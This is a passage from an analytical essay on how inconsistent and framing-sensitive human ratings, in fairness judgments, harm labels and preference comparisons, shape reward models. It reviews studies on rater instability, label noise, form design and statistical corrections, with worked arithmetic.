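| Type of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
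| Constructed preference | 14 | A suggestion to move on from a discussion of slavery, scored 90 and 59 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's sentence, scored 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be good, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected only ratings that had changed a lot, so steady preferences could not appear in their sample, and the 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't apply to ratings in general. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each type is overall.

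The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about greetings and thanks, so their classification of all 18 inconsistencies on such generic content as non-attitudes is nearly true by definition. A rater who scored a greeting at 10 may have misread the scale, which would make the inconsistency an artefact instead. Non-attitudes would be even harder to identify in fairness judgments, since most cases give a rater something to care about.

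### When two questions only look the same

To find repeated questions in data that others had collected, Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and treated two prompts as similar if their embeddings were close enough. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs rated by the same person, or 20%, had scores at least 15 points apart. But the chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the rest, people could have had good reason to score one reply higher. In an appendix, the researchers applied the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool of pairs and found a rate of 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

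The problem is clearer in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's scores on similar prompts instead. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. But this figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently.

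The better evidence comes from the three pairs they judged to be equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. Some of the wording differences still look like reasons:

- One prompt asks which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other asks where its chief executive studied. These are different questions, although both are harmless, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.
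- Two prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but only one adds "without exploiting them". Here 22% of raters gave scores that far apart, and some could probably defend the difference.
- Two prompts ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. This is the closest match, and 24% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. One gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second.

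The reactor prompts are therefore fairly good evidence of a framing effect, but they are only one pair. On the four pairs meant to differ, about 8% of ratings put the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these ratings as non-attitudes, but one researcher decided which prompt was worse, and other people might disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a test of answer order but don't run it.

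In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's judgments of how similar pairs of chatbot replies were in meaning. Comparing the replies sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. They used a different embedding model and compared replies instead of prompts, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Embeddings are still a quick way to find candidate pairs, but people should then check whether the two versions deserve the same answer.

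### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If so, such raters would seriously affect safety training. No rater in PluriHarms judged the same prompt twice, however, so "inconsistent" here does not mean that someone gave different answers to an identical prompt.

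The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They then removed the half of raters with the highest ratios.

This could easily penalise careful raters. One prompt in the dataset asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and another asks for a graphic account of the cat's injuries and decline. A rater who scores these at 50 and 95 varies more within the theme than one who scores both at 95, yet Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the graphic prompt as worse.

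The same problem affects their claim that inconsistency biases the data in one direction. The less consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average, which the researchers take as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive. But people who condemn everything in a theme will tend to have low ratios and high harm ratings, while people who separate mild prompts from serious ones will tend to have the opposite. The researchers also say that filtering shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves, and removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

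The researchers simulated panels of five raters and gave a prompt a verdict of harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or report how many verdicts would change after removing half of the raters at random. Almost any change in the panel could change the verdict on prompts with ratings near 50.

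The result is good evidence that the choice of raters affects borderline verdicts, but weak evidence that the people removed had unstable views. Developers would also struggle to identify such people in advance, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

### Inattention and other objections

Carelessness is the simplest explanation when someone scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that even people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently give inconsistent scores. But they don't report separate figures for those people, and someone who passes a check can still lose concentration a minute later.

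The kidney experiments provide a better answer to the objection. Participants saw the controversial and uncontroversial pairs in the same sessions, so careless clicking should have affected both. In the larger study, the highest rate of instability on any uncontroversial pair was about 1%. Random clicking on 2% of pairs would produce that rate, since about half of those clicks would land on the unpopular patient. The same carelessness would explain only about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability on the controversial pairs. Hurried reading could change more answers when the choice is close, but people spent longer on their unusual answers, which suggests that they were hesitating.

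Averaging ratings from enough people cancels out random errors, such as those of undecided raters who are equally likely to err in either direction. But it doesn't remove the error when a phrase in the question pushes most people the same way, as the wording of the reactor prompts seems to have done. Ghafouri and colleagues support this point mainly with the link between inconsistency and permissive ratings, but the framing evidence supports it better.

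A more technical objection is that statistical models can already allow for unreliable raters and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that their four types need different treatment. More ratings can help with a close call, whereas a confusing scale needs fixing. This seems right, but the distinction is only useful if developers can tell the types apart, and so far a researcher has had to judge each case.

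### Stability in other tasks

People can be very consistent when a task is clear, as with the uncontroversial kidney pairs, but they were much less consistent when choosing between chatbot replies in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people compared replies to their own requests, then compared the same replies again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

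The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to train and test their model, which left 291 pairs. Strong preferences probably are more stable, given the findings on close calls, but this experiment is too small to establish that. The 15-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 37 points, even before accounting for the fact that all 75 comparisons came from ten people.

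Repeats can also show whether a rater is becoming stricter or more lenient. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers, and one of the available labels was "annoying". On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the other changed two to it and none away. An annotator who was becoming stricter should change more labels to "annoying" than away from it, but a statistical test found no sign of this.

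But that is too few changes to learn much from. The second annotator labelled 5.6% of one group of recent papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in a batch from a later day. A developer should therefore track how often each rater gives each answer over time, as well as whether their repeat answers match. The cases need to be in random order, as they were here, or a run of harder cases could look like drift.

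Measured consistency also depends on which cases are repeated. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked two annotators to rescore 250 texts after four months, on a scale from fully objective to fully subjective. The correlations between their first and second scores were only 0.58 and 0.42. But 220 of the texts were chosen because the original annotators strongly disagreed about them, so these correlations are weak evidence of how consistently people would score the other 750 texts in the dataset.

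The annotators recognised some of the texts but couldn't remember their scores, which suggests that four months is long enough to prevent people from copying their earlier answers. One annotator thought that reading several subjective texts in a row had led to more objective scores for the texts that followed. If people see different cases before judging the same one again, a change in their answer could therefore come from those cases as well as from the passage of time.

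People may also be consistent in one part of a judgment but not in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Similarly, a rater might notice the tailor's missed payments every time but vary in how much they count against him. Asking the rater on both occasions which fact mattered most would help show which part of the judgment changed.

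### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose a rater gives their less usual answer to a case 14% of the time, as people did on the least stable kidney pair. If they see the case twice, they contradict themselves when they give the usual answer and then the unusual one, or the reverse. If each answer is independent of the other, the probability is

2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24

So about 24% of this rater's repeated pairs would conflict, compared with half if the rater answered at random.

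The figure is lower when some raters are more consistent than others. If half of the raters always give the same answer and the other half give their less common answer 28% of the time, the average is still 14%, but answers conflict on only about 20% of repeated pairs. The variation between people on that kidney pair also implies about 20%.

Response stability is harder to compare between audits because it depends on how many times each person sees a case. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has an average stability of 75% if they see a case twice, but about 59% if they see it twenty times, because chance agreement has less effect over more repeats. The share of conflicting pairs doesn't have this problem, since it averages 50% for the coin-tosser however often they see the case.

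The overall conflict rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose 80% of the cases are easy, with conflicting answers on 2% of repeats, and 20% are contested, with conflicting answers on 24%. The overall rate is 6.4%, which looks reassuring even though the rate is much higher for the contested cases, which most need checking. The developer should choose repeats at random within each group and report the groups separately.

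Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to estimate individual consistency, but that is too few to compare raters reliably. A rater who contradicts themselves 24% of the time in the long run would usually do so on two to eight of 20 repeats. Repeats are therefore much more useful for measuring the consistency of a whole panel than for deciding which raters' answers should get less weight.

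It also makes sense to repeat some cases within a session and others a week or two later. If 15% of repeats conflict within a session and 24% conflict a week later, the 15% probably reflects hesitation or inattention, and the extra nine percentage points suggest something changed between the sessions.

The wording test can use separate groups, so that nobody sees both versions. Suppose 400 raters read that the tailor repaid 60% of his loans, and 62% of them choose the split. Another 400 read that he failed to repay 40%, and 50% choose it. The difference is 12 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

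0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 400) = 0.12 ± 0.07

The wording therefore changes support for the split by somewhere between 5 and 19 points. Ordinary inconsistency in people's answers can't easily explain the gap, because it would affect both groups about equally.

Showing each wording to a separate group of raters can't reveal how many individuals the wording affects, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. The developer has to show both wordings to the same raters, several days apart, and compare the result with how often answers change when the same wording is shown twice. If 30% of answers change when the wording does, and 24% change when it doesn't, the wording accounts for only the extra six points.

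## What unstable judgments do to a reward model

Suppose a developer finds that raters contradict themselves on about a quarter of repeated cases. The effect on the reward model depends on whether the changes are random or favour one of the answers. Random changes weaken what the model learns, while changes that consistently favour one answer can make it prefer the wrong one.

### Random flips

Say 80% of raters have a settled view that splitting the loan is fairer, and the rest favour giving the baker everything. On any one occasion, each rater has a 15% chance of clicking on the answer they don't usually choose. Such raters would contradict themselves on about 26% of repeats. If p is the share who really favour the split and e is the chance of a flip, the split gets the votes of supporters who answer as usual and of opponents who flip:

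p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 80% of people prefer the split and each judgment flips with probability e = 0.15, the split wins 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71 of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), so the flips shrink the gap from 1.39 to 0.90. The split still scores higher because flips multiply the share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, which stays positive as long as people flip less than half the time.

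Flips increase the number of votes needed in close cases. If 55% of raters favour the split, flips reduce its share of the votes to 53.5%. A developer would then need about 780 votes for the 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%, compared with about 380 without flips.

A uniform flip rate also shrinks the reward gap most in the clearest cases. When 99% of raters agree, the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.68, while at 55% it falls only from 0.20 to 0.14. But real raters don't flip uniformly. In the kidney experiments, people almost never changed their answers on uncontroversial pairs, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise describes noise in preference data as concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. The gap therefore probably stays mostly intact in clear cases and shrinks somewhat in close ones, where it was already small.

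A smaller gap means training changes the chatbot less. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, a chatbot that first recommended the split half the time would recommend it 71% of the time after training instead of 80%. The developer could lower the weight to compensate, but that would also strengthen the effect of every mistake in the reward model.

All of this assumes that both camps flip equally often. Suppose 60% of raters usually favour the split but vote against it 30% of the time, perhaps because the baker's record bothers them, while the other 40% usually oppose it and vote for it only 5% of the time. The split then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44% of the votes, and loses although most raters usually favour it. The developer would need to ask each rater the same question enough times to see their usual answer and notice this.

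### A shift in one direction

Now suppose that 70% of raters choose the split under one condition and only 40% under another. The conditions could be two wordings, two screen layouts or two groups of raters. If w is the share of the data that comes from the first condition, the split's overall share is

0.7w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.3w

This is above 50% only if w is more than a third.

| Data from the first condition | Votes for the split | Score gap in favour of the split |
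|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

Collecting more votes with the same mix of conditions doesn't help. If a quarter of the votes came from the first condition, the split's share would be 47.5%. With 100 votes, the margin of error would be 10 percentage points, so the developer could see that the result was uncertain. With 10,000 votes, the margin would be one point, and the developer would be confident that raters preferred the baker.

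We can't tell from the arithmetic which order is right. If the conditions differ in a way that should affect the answer, such as the size of the loan, the model has learned an average that fits neither condition.

The winners and losers of a decision can produce this pattern. Suppose a lender asks its applicants to compare two chatbot answers, one defending its lending rule and one criticising it, and 70% of approved applicants and 40% of refused applicants think the defence is fairer. A lender that approves half its applicants will train a reward model that favours the defence, while one that approves a quarter will train a model that favours the criticism. If the first lender cut its approvals to a quarter during a recession and retrained the model, the preference would reverse even if opinion within each group stayed the same.

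A similar calculation can be done with real data, using the fitted ratings from the Mechanical Turk experiment. Among workers who expected to pass, the algorithm with unequal error rates would have earned a higher average rating than the even-handed one if its pass rate had been about 38 percentage points higher.

The effect of using two wordings also depends on whether the wording is in the reward model's training text. "Repaid 60% of his loans" and "failed to repay 40%" are part of the case, which is in that text, so the model can learn to score the split highly after the first phrase and poorly after the second. The chatbot might then give a loan officer different advice depending on how the officer described the tailor. But the question put to raters usually isn't in the training text, so if half of them saw one question and half saw another, the model can only learn a mixture of the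 two groups' judgments.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that language models judged fewer allocations favourably when asked whether each was "fair" instead of "acceptable", much as Hosseini and Khanna had found with people in 2025. The change in wording could be harmless if it affected both answers equally. Suppose 70% of raters call the split acceptable and 55% call it fair, while 60% call giving the baker everything acceptable and 45% call it fair. The split leads by 10 points under either question. But if the developer took the split's rating from the "fair" batch and the other from the "acceptable" batch, giving the baker everything would win by 60 to 55.

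### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the alternative and see whether the person notices. Wu (2026) tried this in *Aligning to Illusions* with 50 people recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from the HH-RLHF dataset and justified some of the choices on a separate page. On four trials, that page showed the answer the participant had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

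Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The justification page showed a rival answer describing Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% of votes followed by a missed swap can still be meaningful. A missed swap doesn't corrupt a label, because the swap came after the vote and ordinary rating sites don't make such swaps. People who didn't object may have preferred the first answer for good reasons and then forgotten its wording, since the page did not show the two answers together. They may also have noticed the swap, assumed it was a technical fault and carried on. Nine people never objected during the task but described the manipulation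 in a questionnaire afterwards.

The written justifications support this caution:

| Justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the answer that replaced it | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

More than a third of the justifications still reflected the original choice, although the participants had not reported a swap. Only a fifth clearly reflected the replacement. These shares are approximate because AI raters did the initial sorting and some categories required interpretation.

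The result also may not carry over to fairness. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were hard to choose between. Wu cites an earlier experiment on moral attitudes in which people detected between a third and a half of the reversals. Testing whether the 50 participants had stable preferences would require showing them the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

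The experiment is better evidence against using raters' justifications to check their choices. A rater can write a fluent defence of an answer they rejected, so asking for reasons won't reliably catch wrong clicks or a software fault. Wu cites studies in which reversing people's choices changed their later preferences, so a faulty confirmation page might do lasting harm.

### Corrupting the labels on purpose

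Wu measured how bad labels affect training by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons, then training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Wu tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels, recording how often each model scored the preferred answer higher and the average gap between the two answers' scores.

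The small model's gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the large model's when about 33% were. The small model's accuracy fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. We would expect this from the flip formula, since random errors shrink gaps long before they reverse them.

However, the formula implies that the gap should have halved by the time a quarter of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's gap had not. The formula also describes scores that have fully settled, whereas Wu's models made only one pass through the data. Wu had no measurements between 30% and 50%, so the figure of 33% depends on the curve fitted to the results.

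Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which seems too strong. With half of the labels swapped, the small model lost 17.4 points and fell to chance, so the 4.5 points it lost with 30% swapped were about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. But a developer would probably overlook the 0.9-point loss with 10% swapped, even though the model then chose a different winner than the uncorrupted model did on 11% of the test pairs. Some of those differences may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

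Other experiments also find that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were arbitrary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons in which noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. The results still followed the trend predicted by the paper's theory, though less closely, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more comparisons.

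*Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested systematic "shift" noise, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. This doesn't show that systematic errors are harmless, because the paper's labels record degrees of preference, and a shift from "slightly better" to "much better" changes the strength of a preference without changing the winner. The shift in the 70-to-40 example is dangerous because it is large enough to cross the midpoint.

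### Errors in close cases

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels based on the size of the score gap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest gaps changed the small model's verdict on 23% of the test pairs, about the same as with random swaps. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps changed its verdict on 40%, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. The larger model also lost nearly all of its signal when the labels on the smallest-gap pairs were swapped.

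This is worrying because people waver most on close cases. But a person who can't decide picks each answer about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. The experiment is therefore less like hesitation than like a wording that leads people to the wrong answer on every close case. The amount of damage is also surprising, because a wrong label on a clear case contradicts more of what the model has learned and should change the model more. Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close cases, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

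Bad labels can also leave a model relying on superficial features. When half the labels were swapped, the small model's scores no longer predicted which answer people had preferred, but they still tended to be higher for longer answers. A reward model trained on very unstable fairness judgments might favour the decision with the longest explanation.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

A reward model matters because of the answers it selects. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used each corrupted reward model to pick the best of the first one, two, four and so on up to 64. Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that model also did the picking, the quality score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and with half of the labels swapped, picking from 64 answers was no better than choosing one at random.

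If flips only shrank the gaps between scores, the order of the answers would not have changed, and the best answer would have stayed the same. Wu's result therefore suggests that with limited data, random errors also change the order.

The scores that the corrupted models gave their top-scoring answers kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, even for the model trained on pure noise. This had to happen, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first. A developer who watches only the reward model's score will therefore always see what looks like progress.

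The size of the gain is less certain. A reward model trained on the same data judged the answers, so the test measured agreement with that model rather than which answers people preferred. The test also favoured answers chosen by the uncorrupted model. Wu did not use the corrupted models to train a chatbot.

### Five versions of one form

Wu created the errors artificially, but Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Annotation Sensitivity* that an ordinary change to a rating form can alter both the labels and the models trained on them. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a form for labelling tweets as offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. Every version used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

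| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate speech first, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offensive language first, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

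Putting both questions on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or the layout may have made them treat the categories as alternatives. Kern and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. They suspect the one-screen layout is the most common, since it takes the fewest clicks.

They then trained a small language model, BERT, on the labels from each version and compared the predictions for 750 new tweets. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the four models trained on two-screen versions scored 0.86 to 0.90 with one another on offensive language. The model trained on the one-screen version scored only 0.68 to 0.75 with them. The labels seem to have shifted systematically between the one-screen and two-screen versions, and the shift seems to have remained after training.

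For hate speech, by contrast, the majority labels from the five versions agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60, but the models' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, and the one-screen model did not stand out. Training apparently averaged away much of the disagreement between small groups of raters. But without a second set of labels from the same form, we can't tell how much of the original disagreement came from the form and how much from having different raters.

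No version of the form was clearly the best, and models did not do better when the same form was used to collect their training and test labels. Measured performance also varied with the form used for testing, so a developer who uses only one form can't tell how much the results depend on it. Kern and colleagues recommend using several forms for both training and testing.

### The same tweets with newer models

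In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) returned to the same 3,000 tweets and had seven language models rate them, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They used 12 versions of the task, varying whether the model judged both categories together, whether it labelled one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also stated its confidence.

Typical agreement between a model's labels was 0.91 when it repeated the same version and 0.76 when the version changed, so repeating one version would have made most of these models look dependable. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and task.

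The study also shows that the usual margin of error covers only a small part of the uncertainty. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone puts a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way on the estimated share of tweets with offensive language. Including the differences between task versions raises the margin to about 11 points. Labelling more tweets with the same version would reduce only the sampling error.

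A developer also can't test a form on AI raters and assume that people will react the same way. Asking about both categories together lowered people's labels of offensive language by 6 points but raised the language models' labels by about 2.7. Reiter and colleagues trained no models on the new labels, so their study updates the evidence on collecting labels but not on how those labels affect trained models.

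### From fairness judgments to a trained chatbot

No published study seems to have traced a shift in people's fairness judgments through to its effect on a trained language model. Apart from the work on flattery, the closest studies each cover only part of that process.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, people who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything. Telling raters what the data is for may therefore shift every judgment in a dataset. Raters might reasonably hold an AI to a higher standard than themselves, but a developer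 shouldn't then treat their judgments as a record of how people usually behave.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how changing the question put to people affects a reward model trained on their answers, but the questions were about paths in a simple game rather than fairness. In one of their follow-up experiments, teaching people a way to compare paths had no detectable effect on their choices in a new game, yet the reward models trained on those choices led to good play more often. Either the choices differed in a way that the statistical test missed but that affected the reward models, or the improvement was due to chance.

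In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained seven language models separately on ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

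Conservatives rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, but the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on it than those trained on liberals' ratings. Training on generous ratings may change a model less. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that higher ratings for a quality will produce a model with more of it.

Ali and colleagues compared different groups of people rather than similar people under different conditions, and another AI model scored most of the results. They also compared rating scales, but they made the shorter scales by merging answers from a 5-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered if given a shorter scale.

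| Study | What people judged | What changed the labels | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues | Divisions of money | Believing that choices train an AI | No language model |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Paths in a game | The question, or lessons in comparing paths | Reward models for the game |
| Kern and colleagues | Offensive tweets | The layout of the form | Small text classifiers |
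| Wu | Chatbot answers | Deliberate swaps | Reward models |
| Ali and colleagues | Toxicity and emotional awareness | Who did the rating | Language models |

A large, consistent shift in fairness judgments would therefore probably reach a trained model, since each step has happened with some kind of judgment. The size of the effect is unknown. A chatbot also learns about fairness from its earlier training, which could weaken the effect of a few thousand votes.

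### The missing experiment

A direct test could combine the random pass or fail from the Mechanical Turk experiment with the training that Ali and colleagues used. Researchers would write 1,800 fairness cases with two chatbot answers each, one defending the decision and one criticising it. Raters would first apply for a small bonus and be told that an algorithm had granted or refused it, though the outcome would be random. They would then judge cases about similar algorithms.

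The researchers would need three datasets, one from raters who got the bonus and two from separate groups of raters who did not. The last two would differ from each other only by chance, so comparing them would provide the baseline missing from the comparison of forms. With three votes per case, each dataset would contain 5,400 judgments, about as many as Ali and colleagues collected for each quality they studied. At 50 cents a judgment, all three would cost $8,100.

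The next step would be to train several copies of the same language model on each dataset and ask them about cases that none of the raters had seen. People with no stake would record whether each answer defended or criticised the decision, without knowing which dataset the model was trained on. If the models trained on winners' ratings differed from those trained on losers' ratings by more than the two sets of losers' models differed from each other, the shift in judgments would have carried over to the models.

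The researchers could test the arithmetic by training more copies on mixtures of winners' and losers' votes. If 70% of winners and 40% of losers preferred the defence, the reward model's preference should reverse when winners supply about a third of the data. The chatbot's answers might change at a different point, or hardly change. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with two wordings of the question, keeping the wording out of the training text.

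## Correcting for instability after collection

A developer who discovers that wording or self-interest has changed how people voted may be unable to collect the votes again. Several corrections are still possible, but each depends on an assumption about how the errors arose, and the developer can rarely check that assumption from the votes alone.

### Adjusting for recorded conditions

If each row of data records the wording, the order of the answers and the rater's own position, the developer can estimate the effect of each and calculate the result for a different mix. In the earlier lender example, 70% of approved applicants and 40% of refused ones preferred the answer defending the lending rule. If 800 approved and 200 refused applicants vote, that answer gets 560 + 80 = 640 votes, or 64%.

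The 80-to-20 mix reflects only who happened to reply. To give the two groups equal influence, the developer can count each approved applicant's vote as 0.625 and each refused applicant's as 2.5, which lowers support for the defence to 55%. Other weights are just as easy to calculate:

| Weight on approved applicants | Possible reason | Support for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | They cast 80% of the votes | 64% |
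| 50% | Neither position should count for more | 55% |
| 30% | The lender approves 30% of all its applicants | 49% |
| 0% | Refused applicants suffer most from a bad rule | 40% |

All four results come from the same votes. Choosing between them means deciding whose view of the rule should count. That is a judgment about fairness, and more votes wouldn't settle it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also call the choice a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Giving a small group much more weight also makes the result less certain. The margin of error is about 3 points with the original mix but about 5 points in the 30% row, so the 49% there doesn't show which side has the majority.

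Weights are easier to choose when the shift is an artefact. If two wordings are equally clear, it is reasonable to give the answers to each equal weight, and if one wording misled people, its answers should get no weight. If a condition, such as the size of the loan, is a good reason for a different answer, it should go in the reward model's input instead. *AllotNet* (2026) does something similar for judgments about humanitarian aid. It learns several sets of priorities and uses recorded facts about the context to weight them, though its validation used a synthetic population.

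Adjustment works only for conditions that someone recorded and that varied. If every rater read the same question, nobody can estimate how a different question would have changed their judgments. Adjustment works best when the developer assigned the conditions at random. Loan approvals are not random, so the 30-point gap in fairness judgments between approved and refused applicants may partly reflect real faults that the refused applicants noticed.

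### Giving consistent raters more weight

If raters judged some cases twice, the developer could drop those who contradicted themselves or give their votes less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing this with answers they class as non-attitudes. Applying it to raters in general assumes that inconsistent people hold much the same views as consistent ones.

People on one side of a question often change their answers more than people on the other, and dropping inconsistent raters can then skew the result. In the earlier example, 60% of raters usually favoured the split, but it got only 44% of the votes because its usual supporters voted against it 30% of the time, while its opponents voted for it only 5% of the time. Suppose the developer asks everyone twice and keeps only the raters who gave the same answer both times. About 58% of the split's usual supporters would remain, compared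 with about 90% of its opponents. The split's share of the votes would then fall to 42%, even further from the 60% who usually favour it.

Filtering out inconsistent raters or giving them less weight reduces the influence of people who see merit in both answers. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent raters were also more permissive, and removing them reportedly reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

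A more promising use of repeats is to count each person once, by the answer they give most often. If the developer asked everyone five times, the split would get just over 50%, and more repeats would bring it closer to 60%. But this gives someone who leans slightly towards the split as much influence as someone who is certain about the baker. Developers will disagree about whether conviction should count.

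Consistency also doesn't show that a person is impartial. A filter that removes inconsistent people keeps a refused loan applicant who condemns the lender every time, and that applicant's judgments then have more influence because fewer people remain.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Some training methods correct for wrong votes without identifying them. During training, each vote normally produces a loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the chosen answer. (It is minus the logarithm of that probability.) Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjust this loss for direct preference optimisation, and the same adjustment works for reward models. If raters flip their votes with probability ε, the corrected loss is

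[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded vote − ε × loss for the opposite vote] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.15 and the model gives the split a probability of 80%. The ordinary loss is 0.223 for a vote for the split and 1.609 for a vote for the baker. The corrected losses are −0.074 and 1.906. Someone who really prefers the split votes for it 85% of the time, so their average corrected loss is

0.85 × (−0.074) + 0.15 × 1.906 = 0.223

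This is the loss their real preference would have produced. The wrong votes are still in the data, but on average they no longer distort training. For a single pair of answers, the correction subtracts ε from the recorded share and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, which turns a vote of 71% back into the 80% who really favour the split.

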